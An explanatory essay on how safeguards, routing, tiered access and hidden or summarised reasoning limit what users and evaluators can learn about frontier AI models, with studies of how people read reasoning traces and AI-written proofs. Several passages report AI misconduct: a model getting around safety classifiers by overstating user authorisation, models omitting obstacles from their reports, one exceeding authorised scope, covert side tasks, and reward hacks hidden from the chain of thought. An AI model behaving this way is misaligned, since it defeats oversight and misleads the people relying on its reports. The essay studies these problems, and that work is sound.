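# Can people understand a powerful AI system they reach only through filters and restricted access?

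## What stands between a powerful AI system and the people who read it?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it calculates how probable each possible next piece is, given the text so far, and picks one. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, first train these programs on enormous collections of text, then train them to answer questions and carry out tasks.

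The strongest models of 2026 are reasoning models. Before answering, such a model writes out a chain of thought, in which it splits the problem up, tries an approach, spots a mistake and starts again. This text can be many times as long as the answer. While working, the model may also issue tool calls, which are short structured commands that tell other software to do something, such as search the web or run a program. The results come back as text, and the model continues from there. One exchange can therefore leave behind a chain of thought, a series of tool calls with their results, and an answer.

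Most people read only the answer, and it may not come from the model they chose. Developers, and the businesses that build products on their models, place software between the model and its readers. Some of this software blocks dangerous material, some protects trade secrets, and some just keeps the screen uncluttered. All of it affects what readers can understand about the system and what they can check.

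### One request, layer by layer

Suppose an engineer maintains a hospital's appointment software. She has found a flaw in it and wants her managers to pay for the repair, so she asks an AI assistant for a working exploit, code that proves an attacker could use the flaw. She reaches the assistant through a product that a software company has built on Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Anthropic's most capable model. The sequence that follows is simplified, because real products merge or skip some layers and a filter can run while the model is still writing.

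The software company, as operator of the product, has placed a block of instructions called the system prompt before her question. It sets the assistant's name, manner, tasks and limits. Users do not normally see this text, and it can change a model's conduct a good deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long test report released in September with Claude Mythos 5.1, a close relative of Fable, reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests in tests on Anthropic's own website. Instructions can also make a model's conduct worse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 complied more often than other recent Claude models with system prompts that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false, where it judged the harm to be low.

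The engineer's request next reaches an output filter, a separate classifier that reads requests or answers and blocks or replaces some of them. When it checks a request before the main model starts work, it is also called an input filter. Anthropic has run classifiers on both inputs and outputs since at least May 2025, at first to withhold information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude 4 with new safety measures targeting CBRN misuse*. The classifiers now cover more topics. Fable's stop most biology research tasks, exploit generation and penetration testing (attempts to break into a system to find its weak points), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The engineer has asked for an exploit, and nothing in her message proves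 that she works for the hospital.

A blocked request may still get an answer. Anthropic uses routing, which means passing a request to a different model from the one the user chose, with or without notice. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it; blocked biology requests go to Claude Opus 5. The change of model affects the answer. When the arrangement first appeared in June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it would receive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced the June release, reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The share could be much higher for a security engineer, who may spend most of her working day on the filtered subject.

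Whichever model receives the request writes a chain of thought, makes tool calls and drafts an answer. A filter can then check the draft and let it through, cut it off or replace it.

Developers often withhold the raw, or unedited, chain of thought and instead show a reasoning summary, a shorter version written by a model. Anthropic already condensed especially long reasoning this way for the Claude 4 models of May 2025, though it said at the time that only about 5% of cases needed it.

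Customers receive some reasoning in a form they can use but cannot read. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, described an example from September 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's default software. It scored 99.9% with software that carried an opaque reasoning state from one request to the next and also compressed long conversations. Because of the compression, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the hidden reasoning. Even so, that reasoning may have mattered a great deal to the result, and the testers could not inspect it.

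Finally, the product formats the answer for display. It may collapse twenty tool calls into one line or leave them out, so the engineer reads only what remains.

The provider can still read what the user writes. Anthropic's safeguards check for patterns of misuse across many requests, and Help Net Security reports that the company keeps exchanges for 30 days for safety monitoring unless the customer has a special arrangement. Eligible businesses can opt for no retention.

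### Who gets which version

A hospital could apply for a different tier to try to get its engineer past the filter. Under tiered access, a company offers one system with different abilities or safeguards to different groups of approved users. As of late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI release their strongest models this way.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The two have identical weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these in Mythos for people and organisations it has vetted through separate verification programmes for the life sciences and cybersecurity. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, was released on 9 November and has the same design, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*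 (2026).

The boundary between the two moves from one release to the next. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and about 40% in biology. Business customers on the Enterprise plan can also benefit from Mythos, the less restricted model, without joining the cyber programme. They do so through Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos and is built to scan code for flaws.

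OpenAI combines safeguards on a general model with separate models for specialists. GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release on 3 September, was its first model to reach the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended software and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the version for ordinary customers refuses "advanced cybersecurity tasks". Two days earlier, when Fortune (2026) asked who would get the full cyber abilities, OpenAI mentioned the US government and companies in its trusted access programme, but declined to name the companies.

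That programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported. Daybreak Blue is for defenders. Daybreak Red is for offensive red teaming, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) describes it as the route to OpenAI's advanced or nonpublic models. On 5 November selected Red customers received GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained specifically to find and validate exploitable flaws. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on a test named RemoteExploitBench, while GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue refused every one. A customer who has passed one level of vetting may therefore still get only refusals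 on some kinds of work.

The newest release shows how much a model's abilities can differ from what the public can get out of it. OpenAI dropped a planned GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, partly because it did not stay well enough within the scope its users had authorised, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In mid-November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol to paying ChatGPT users. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI tightened the default restrictions, and it concedes that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for cybersecurity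 work that it permits. A customer who compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra by their answers to security questions could easily conclude that the newer model was less capable.

The trade press has drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* told banks to assume that attackers now have the same tools as defenders, because GPT-6.2 had put abilities comparable to those of the restricted cyber model on open sale. That confuses what the weights can do with what the product will do. The worry is still fair, because only the safeguards stop the product from doing what the weights can do, and in early tests the GPT-6.2 models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get round their rules. OpenAI says it has since adjusted the limits.

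Both companies say they restrict access mainly to prevent misuse, since the same skills help defenders and attackers find flaws. OpenAI also cites the danger that a model takes harmful actions nobody authorised. Anthropic also wants to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs and so copies its abilities without its safeguards. For this reason, it guards Claude's reasoning as well as its answers.

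### Four readers of the same exchange

Several people besides the hospital engineer might want to know what happened to her request. The table compares her with a customer whom Anthropic has approved for Mythos, an outside evaluator (a person or organization that tests the developer's models or checks its claims but isn't employed by it), and an employee of the developer with the necessary permissions. It shows a typical arrangement, and individual contracts differ.

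| Part of the exchange | Ordinary user | Vetted customer | Outside evaluator | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's hidden instructions | No | Only if the customer wrote them | Often tests without any, or writes new ones | Yes, where logs exist |
| Filter's decision | Only its effect | Only its effect, and less often | Sometimes has the filter switched off | Yes |
| Model that answers | Opus 4.8 in place of Fable | Mythos | Often a pre-release version | Any version |
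| Chain of thought | A summary, or nothing | Usually the same | Sometimes raw | Raw |
| Answer | From the weaker model | From the model requested | From the version under test | All of them |
| Weights and internal activity | No | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Training data and other people's exchanges | No | No | What the developer hands over | Yes, within internal rules |

The evaluator's column needs the most care, because an evaluator may see further into the system than the engineer but be looking at a different version of it. Anthropic gives outside testers various versions of a model, some trained to decline harmful requests and some not. The blogger thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Findings about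 the early version are informative about the released one, but applying them depends on Anthropic's account of how the two differ.

Rare behaviour shows why the last column matters. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of the completions it monitored. An outsider who collected 1,000 comparable exchanges would have less than a 10% chance of seeing even one case, but Anthropic could find them because it had the logs.

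### Degrees of access

Researchers who test AI systems use the term "black-box access" for being able only to send inputs and read outputs, which every customer can do. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities of the output words. If a model answers "no" to a question, a grey-box reader can see whether the model gave that word a probability of 51% or 99%. A black-box reader sees only the word and would have to ask the question hundreds of times to estimate its probability.

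White-box access means access to the model's weights and internal activations, usually with the right to retrain it. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes as it processes a particular text. Researchers can search them for signs of problems such as deception, even when the text looks innocent. Retraining lets researchers stop the model from refusing requests and measure the abilities its refusals concealed.

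Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data, code, logs and staff rather than the model itself. White-box access does not guarantee it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and study every number in it, and still not know what the developer trained it on or which tests it failed during development.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use much the same divisions. They treat access to the model and information about it as separate scales, and add a third for time, which runs from no access before release to more than 20 working days. (Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.) They then combine the scales into three levels. AL1 pairs black-box access with minimal information, AL2 grey-box access with substantial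 information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information. The levels are meant to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

Charnock and colleagues classify access as black-box whenever the model's internals stay closed, even if the evaluator can read the chain of thought or query a version with its refusals and filters removed. The same label covers a journalist typing into a public app and a specialist questioning a model without safeguards before release. If a report describes its access only as "black-box", readers can't tell which layers stood between the evaluator and the model. This matters because deployed safeguards can hide what a model is able to do.

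### What it means to interpret an output

People may want access to an AI system so they can "interpret" its output, which can mean understanding it, judging whether it is right, or learning why the system produced it. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others.

Suppose the hospital engineer receives a paragraph instead of her exploit, and it concludes that the flaw is real but of low severity. To understand it, she needs to know what "low severity" means in her field and what it implies for her hospital. She doesn't need to see inside any of the hidden layers for that, but the paragraph must be clear.

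Whether the verdict is right depends on facts about the appointment software, so she can check it by trying the attack on a test copy or asking a colleague to. Here too she can get a long way without seeing inside the AI system, provided that she has the skill and time and that the answer gives her enough to test. Mathematics is an extreme case. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a program can check each step. Very few people could understand the result, but a computer can confirm that the steps are valid without anyone knowing how the models arrived at them.

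Much everyday work has no such checker, so the reader relies on the system's own account of what it did. In OpenAI's tests, both GPT-6.2 models left obstacles they ran into out of their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did, according to Infobae. Such a report can be clear and still mislead. Readers could see what was left out if they had the record of tool calls.

Of the three, the reason for the system's verdict is the hardest to establish from outside. The model may have examined the code closely and found that an attacker could do little. The request may have gone to Opus 4.8, which missed a route that Fable would have found. Or the operator may have instructed the assistant to avoid alarming customers. The engineer would read the same paragraph in each case, and a successful test of the flaw would show her that the verdict was wrong but not which explanation was true.

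The raw chain of thought would help, but neither its faithfulness nor its monitorability is guaranteed. Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a particular reader, human or machine, can detect a given behaviour from what that reader is shown. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what goes into its own chain of thought and at completing covert side tasks without detection. The company calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. That seems right, because the tests measured what the model can do on request and don't show that it habitually shapes its reasoning.

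Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes a model's motives even harder to judge. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI also saw more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. An evaluator who sees only the final answer may get a careful refusal and be unable to tell whether a customer would have received the same one.

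## Can people follow and judge what a system writes when nothing is hidden?

Researchers can give readers a model's entire raw chain of thought by using an open-weight model, because anyone who runs one sees everything it writes. This is the best case for a reader, so more open access alone won't fix any trouble people still have following or judging the text.

### Which sentence led to which

A raw chain of thought ought to help readers most when they want to learn why a system produced its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* by asking people which earlier sentences in a chain of thought had influenced a later one. Someone who says that a model chose an approach because it had noticed a certain fact is claiming that one sentence influenced another, so their explanation is wrong if they have misjudged that influence.

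To establish the true answers, the researchers first had two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 word problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions. Both models solved all 15. The researchers then picked a sentence from a chain of thought (the target), deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the target again. If the new sentence meant something different, the target depended on the deleted one.

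Let M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) be the sentence that model M writes after question q and sentences s₁ to sₜ₋₁. The target sentence sₜ depends on an earlier sentence if removing that earlier sentence makes M write something with a different meaning. The method does not test the sentence immediately before the target, because the model just writes that sentence again when it is removed.

Both models always picked the most probable continuation, so any change had to come from the deletion, not chance. Another model scored how close the old and new sentences were in meaning on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted scores of 2 or below as a change and 8 or above as no change, and discarded the scores in between. They also read a sample of 200 sentences themselves and found no misjudgements.

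Eighty people, all with English as their first language and at least a bachelor's degree, then answered 50 questions each. For each question, they saw the problem, the chain of thought up to the target, and four marked sentences, exactly one of which the target depended on. As a hint, they also saw the opening words of the sentence that the model wrote when the crucial one was missing. Participants scored 29.0%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and the best of them reached only 48%. People did no better if they took longer over a question, had a scientific background, or already knew this kind of text.

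One of the questions concerns a runner. James runs three sprints three times a week, each of 60 metres, and the model has to work out his weekly total. The target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." These were the four candidates:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

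The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the fact that the target repeats. Without C, the model starts its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Without B, the model still writes that each sprint is 60 metres, presumably because it can get that distance from the problem itself.

In an even odder case, the model has worked out that 16 glasses cost $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" This doubt depended on the first words of the whole text, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted those words, the model went straight on to state the total. At least half of the participants instead traced the doubt to the sentence that calculates the discounted price. They did better when one calculation led to the next. For example, most saw that "16 divided by 4 is 4" depended on an announcement that the model would now calculate 25%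 of 16.

Pooling the readers' opinions helped only a little. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right 40% of the time. People who agree on why a model wrote something could therefore easily be wrong.

Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's text and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. The overall 29% is therefore an average of one model that people could partly follow and one on which their intuitions misled them. With so few questions per model, the choice of questions may explain some of the gap.

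The problems were easy arithmetic, so it is unclear how far this result applies to a frontier model on a serious task. Short texts and familiar sums should help the reader. But a model that finds a problem trivial hardly needs its chain of thought, so much of the text is filler, and the links between pieces of filler may be stranger than those in a hard proof. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) tests harder material, comparing two maps of the reasoning that a model named QwQ-32B wrote for problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. One map shows how the steps relate according to the language. The other comes from blocking the model's access to an earlier step and measuring how much the probabilities of the words in a later step change. The maps did not align, and they agreed mainly because steps close together tended to be linked on both. Harder problems don't seem to close the gap between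 the links in the language and the measured ones, and untrained readers can't be the cause in this study.

The most important limit is that the tested skill is narrow. Deleting one sentence at a time shows only which sentences the model needed. If a fact appears twice, deleting either copy changes nothing, even if the model uses both. Sentence B in the sprint question may be an example. A different next sentence also doesn't necessarily mean a different answer, since a model can start a sum in several ways and still reach 540 metres.

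A participant who failed the test could still have followed the arithmetic and confirmed that it was right. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, which present a valid path to the solution and convince the reader. Levy and colleagues' participants could read a plausible explanation but could not recover a faithful one from it.

People don't reliably report their own thinking either. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites psychology and neuroscience research showing that people often don't know what drove their behaviour and invent an explanation. An engineer's account of her own reasoning might also do badly if someone could test it by deleting single thoughts from her head. This makes the models seem less unusual, but it doesn't give us more reason to take a chain of thought at face value.

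### Making the reasoning easier to read

A system's writing can also be hard to follow simply because it is long. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a small DeepSeek model wrote an average of over 15,000 tokens (pieces of words) per mathematics question. Felder, Miller and colleagues built a display to make such long reasoning easier to follow. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorts a chain of thought from DeepSeek-R1 into four phases: defining the problem, a first solution, checking and revising, and the final answer. It also writes a short summary of each phase, which readers can click to see the original sentences. One version of the display shows the phases as blocks and the other as a timeline.

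Eighteen people tried both displays and the raw text, with a different problem each time. Afterwards they described the model's strategy, and two researchers graded the descriptions from 0 to 2 without knowing which format each person had used. The median grade was 1.5 with either display and 1.0 with the raw text. Participants also found the displays easier to use, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of them.

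The largest gain was in estimating how much of the reasoning consisted of checking, where participants' median error fell from 14.6 percentage points to 0.3. This is less impressive than it looks, because the displays showed that share directly and people only had to read it off. Still, they learned how much of the reasoning was checking, which they had tended to miss in the raw text. On a question about dates in a medieval war, 88% of the model's steps went on checking and revising. One participant noticed that in all three problems the model had already found the solution by the end of the second phase.

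The displays did not help people decide whether the answer was right. With the raw text, 17 of 18 participants judged this correctly, compared with 17 and 16 with the displays, but the questions were so easy that there was almost no room to improve. Participants also relied on Gemini's grouping and summaries wherever they did not open the original sentences. Felder and colleagues do not claim that the text reflects what happens inside the model, so a reader's better grasp of the strategy applies only to the strategy as written.

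A different approach is to have the model write for the reader. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) instructed an open-weight model, Llama 3.3, to set out its solution in self-contained steps. Each step gives its goal, assumptions and result, and readers can click to see which earlier steps it uses. A reader who finds a mistake can correct that step, and the model then redoes everything after it.

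Schröppel gave 37 people this version and 43 people ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Each person checked four solutions to school mathematics problems, two right and two wrong.

| Measure | Written for users | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions put right, among people who spotted a mistake | 36% | 60% |

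Only the first two differences are statistically significant, so people felt better able to assess the model's work but were no better at it. They may even have been worse. Only 13 of the 37 people with the new format ever correctly recognised a mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 with the ordinary one, but the groups are too small to be sure. Schröppel suspects the length was the cause, since the self-contained steps took about three times as many tokens.

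### Judging whether the answer is right

Scores were low in both of Schröppel's groups. Participants judged about two thirds of the solutions correctly, when accepting every solution without reading it would have scored half. They did no better even though they had the complete working, the problems were from grade school, and the best performers earned a bonus.

One reason may be that people read less carefully when they like the conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that when people read chains of reasoning containing errors, their trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's output. Those who agreed were less likely to examine how the model had reached it. They also accepted missing steps that they assumed were too obvious to mention, whether or not those steps were sound.

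Training can make a model's answers harder to judge. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and then train the model to produce answers that earn higher ratings. In 2024 Wen and colleagues reported that training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing. Raters can only reward what looks right to them, so where they can't tell good answers from bad ones, the training favours whatever persuades them. The experiment used models that are now old, so the size of the effect may differ in the systems of 2026. But the incentive remains wherever developers still train on ratings from people who can't fully check the work.

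Experts do better than lay readers at spotting errors, but only in their own field. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the specialist who runs the website listing the problems, corrected them, explaining that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed.

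By February 2026 OpenAI was more cautious. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presented its attempts at a set of ten research-level problems called First Proof, conceded that correctness in such work is hard to establish without expert review. In August the company released ten further results in a 249-page manuscript, this time with proofs that a computer could check. Specialists who spent several days with the paper still found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent literature without properly citing them, according to Scientific American. OpenAI had initially said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

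### 722 manuscripts from a model nobody else could use

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts. An unreleased, unnamed model had written most of the material. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

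A proof is a good test of reading with nothing hidden, because the whole argument is supposed to be on the page and a competent reader shouldn't need to know anything about its author. These readers couldn't send the model questions, though, so in that respect they had less than black-box access. A referee who gets stuck on a lemma can ask a human author what it means, but nobody outside OpenAI could ask the model for a clearer version or check whether it would produce the same argument twice.

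OpenAI published estimates of the computing power used (about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time for an average result), statistics on the problems attempted, and abridged accounts of the model's reasoning. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, those accounts cover only ten of the 372 families. Leech and colleagues object to calling these compressed summaries "reasoning traces". They also say that OpenAI published the prompts for the same ten families, but other reports say it published none. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, an advisory group of mathematicians had recommended releasing both the prompts and the model's name.

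The selection also affects what outsiders can conclude. The 372 published families make up about 9% of the problems posed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. These would show what kinds of problem the model fails to solve and how often it argues convincingly for something it has not proved, though they would not change whether any particular proof is correct. Some mathematicians also suspect that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, came up with certain questions that were very specific or ran against expert opinion. A journalist asked OpenAI about this, but the company did not answer.

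OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error that invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Those 17 are about 2% of the release, but this figure is a poor guide to the true error rate because nobody could have read the rest closely in so short a time. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious.

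Many specialists could not read far enough to look for errors. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. He told her that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, about one of the high-profile results. The reply described it as "a serious hallucination", but that claim needs checking as much as the paper does.

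Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports mixed opinions of the writing in OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other authors. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data. People edited the paper on one of the most admired results, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, to make it readable.

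### What a Lean proof certifies

A reader can be confident in the results of some of the manuscripts without following the text. OpenAI formalised many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean file contains the definitions, the statement to be proved and every step of the proof, and a program checks the steps. An author must mark any gap with the word "sorry", which Lean reports. Quartz (2026) noted that OpenAI's ten results from August contained no "sorry".

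This is unusually strong evidence. When Lean accepts a proof, the statement in the file follows from the file's definitions. Anyone can rerun the check on their own computer without trusting OpenAI, and a persuasive style doesn't affect the result.

The certificate doesn't guarantee that the file states the right problem. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody had proved for centuries, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a Lean file carelessly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The statement still looks like Goldbach's conjecture, but it is now trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof. A person has to compare the definitions with the original problem, which takes expertise but is usually far less work than reading the proof. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote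 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements of these results matched the original problems.

The certificate also does not guarantee that the paper and the file contain the same proof. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize, along with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the two do not match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a different solution from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. If so, a mathematician who spent a month on the paper would have studied an argument that nobody had certified. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on Lean, told a meeting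 at the Royal Society that the AI companies are doing only one part of the job.

Most of the October release has no certificate. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) counts certificates for 300 main results across 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. (OpenAI withdrew the other three.) For the remaining 58%, readers depend on the prose that Lee's colleague wanted to throw away. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or worth having, and some researchers who examined the October papers found work that other people had already done.

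### Verified but not understood

Verifying a proof means establishing that its conclusion follows, while understanding it means knowing which idea makes it work, well enough to explain it to a colleague, adapt it to another problem or say what would go wrong under a weaker assumption. When people write proofs, readers can usually do both, because the author has to understand the argument to find it and wants others to accept it. With a Lean file, readers can verify a proof without understanding it, because nothing in the argument is hidden but a list of thousands of correct steps doesn't show which few matter most.

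The October release also included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says the result has simplified his work by removing some technical complications. He also doubts that anyone understands the proof yet, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays an article in the Financial Times. The proof hasn't been checked either, so Kim can't yet be sure the result is true. But his example shows that a mathematician can use a theorem without knowing why it holds, as long as it is true.

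Others think this gives up the main purpose of mathematics. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London says the subject was never only about proving results, and that knowing why something is true matters as much as knowing what is true. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics called the publication of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power, not of scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Terence Tao, one of the best-known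 living mathematicians, shared the statement.

The complaint is also practical, because mathematicians often value a proof less for its conclusion than for its methods, which solve other problems. If nobody can extract the method, the field gains only one fact. But Michael Douglas of Harvard University thinks the day of the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Understanding can also come later. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the major results, and specialists have always needed years to digest the hardest human proofs. However, there are now more proofs to digest, and the system that wrote them can't attend the workshops.

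The gap may depend on how a model reaches its result. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that, with Claude's help, he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. 72news.ru, citing another Russian outlet, says that researchers have since verified it. Caraiani called the claimed proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people had built. Experts already know such structures, so they have somewhere to start. Even so, Alpöge himself called it strange that answers now often come before explanations.

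All of this work began with a text that outsiders could read. On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and published the model's output for two of them, on the geometry of rotating needles and on the limits of fast algorithms. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists in the strict mathematical sense, but the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides whether they believe it.

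## What is lost when the reasoning is summarised or withheld?

No one who uses a closed reasoning model sees the raw chain of thought behind its answers. Most users get a summary instead, which they will probably find easier to read than the original.

### What customers get instead

According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, users normally see final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions. The company calls the chain of thought itself "protected reasoning".

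Developers who build software on these models may also receive encrypted reasoning, which lets a model resume its earlier work on a long task without revealing it to them. The provider sends the developer's program an encrypted block, the program returns it with the next request, and the provider's servers decrypt it for the model. In 2025 Anthropic and Google adopted much the same combination of a summary for people and an encrypted block for the next request. Early that year, Anthropic still let customers read the full chain of thought of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

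The companies withhold the full reasoning text chiefly to stop rivals from training on it. OpenAI explains that a chain of thought can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which makes it especially valuable for distillation. Ordinary readers lose that information too. OpenAI and Anthropic also worry that a model trained on the text would lack the original's safeguards.

The protection was weak until recently. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attackers recovered protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0% of attempts on average, compared with 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had updated safeguards. We don't know how often real attackers succeeded, but for a while the restriction may have blocked honest readers more effectively than people with the skill to copy the reasoning.

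Hiding the reasoning may also preserve its value as evidence. If the public could read every chain of thought, a company would be tempted to train its models to keep embarrassing material out of the text. A model trained that way might keep behaving the same way but stop writing about it. Google saw something like this in a small training run that did not feed into any product, according to its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The run put training pressure directly on the chain of thought. Over the run, the share of reward hacks (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly) that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

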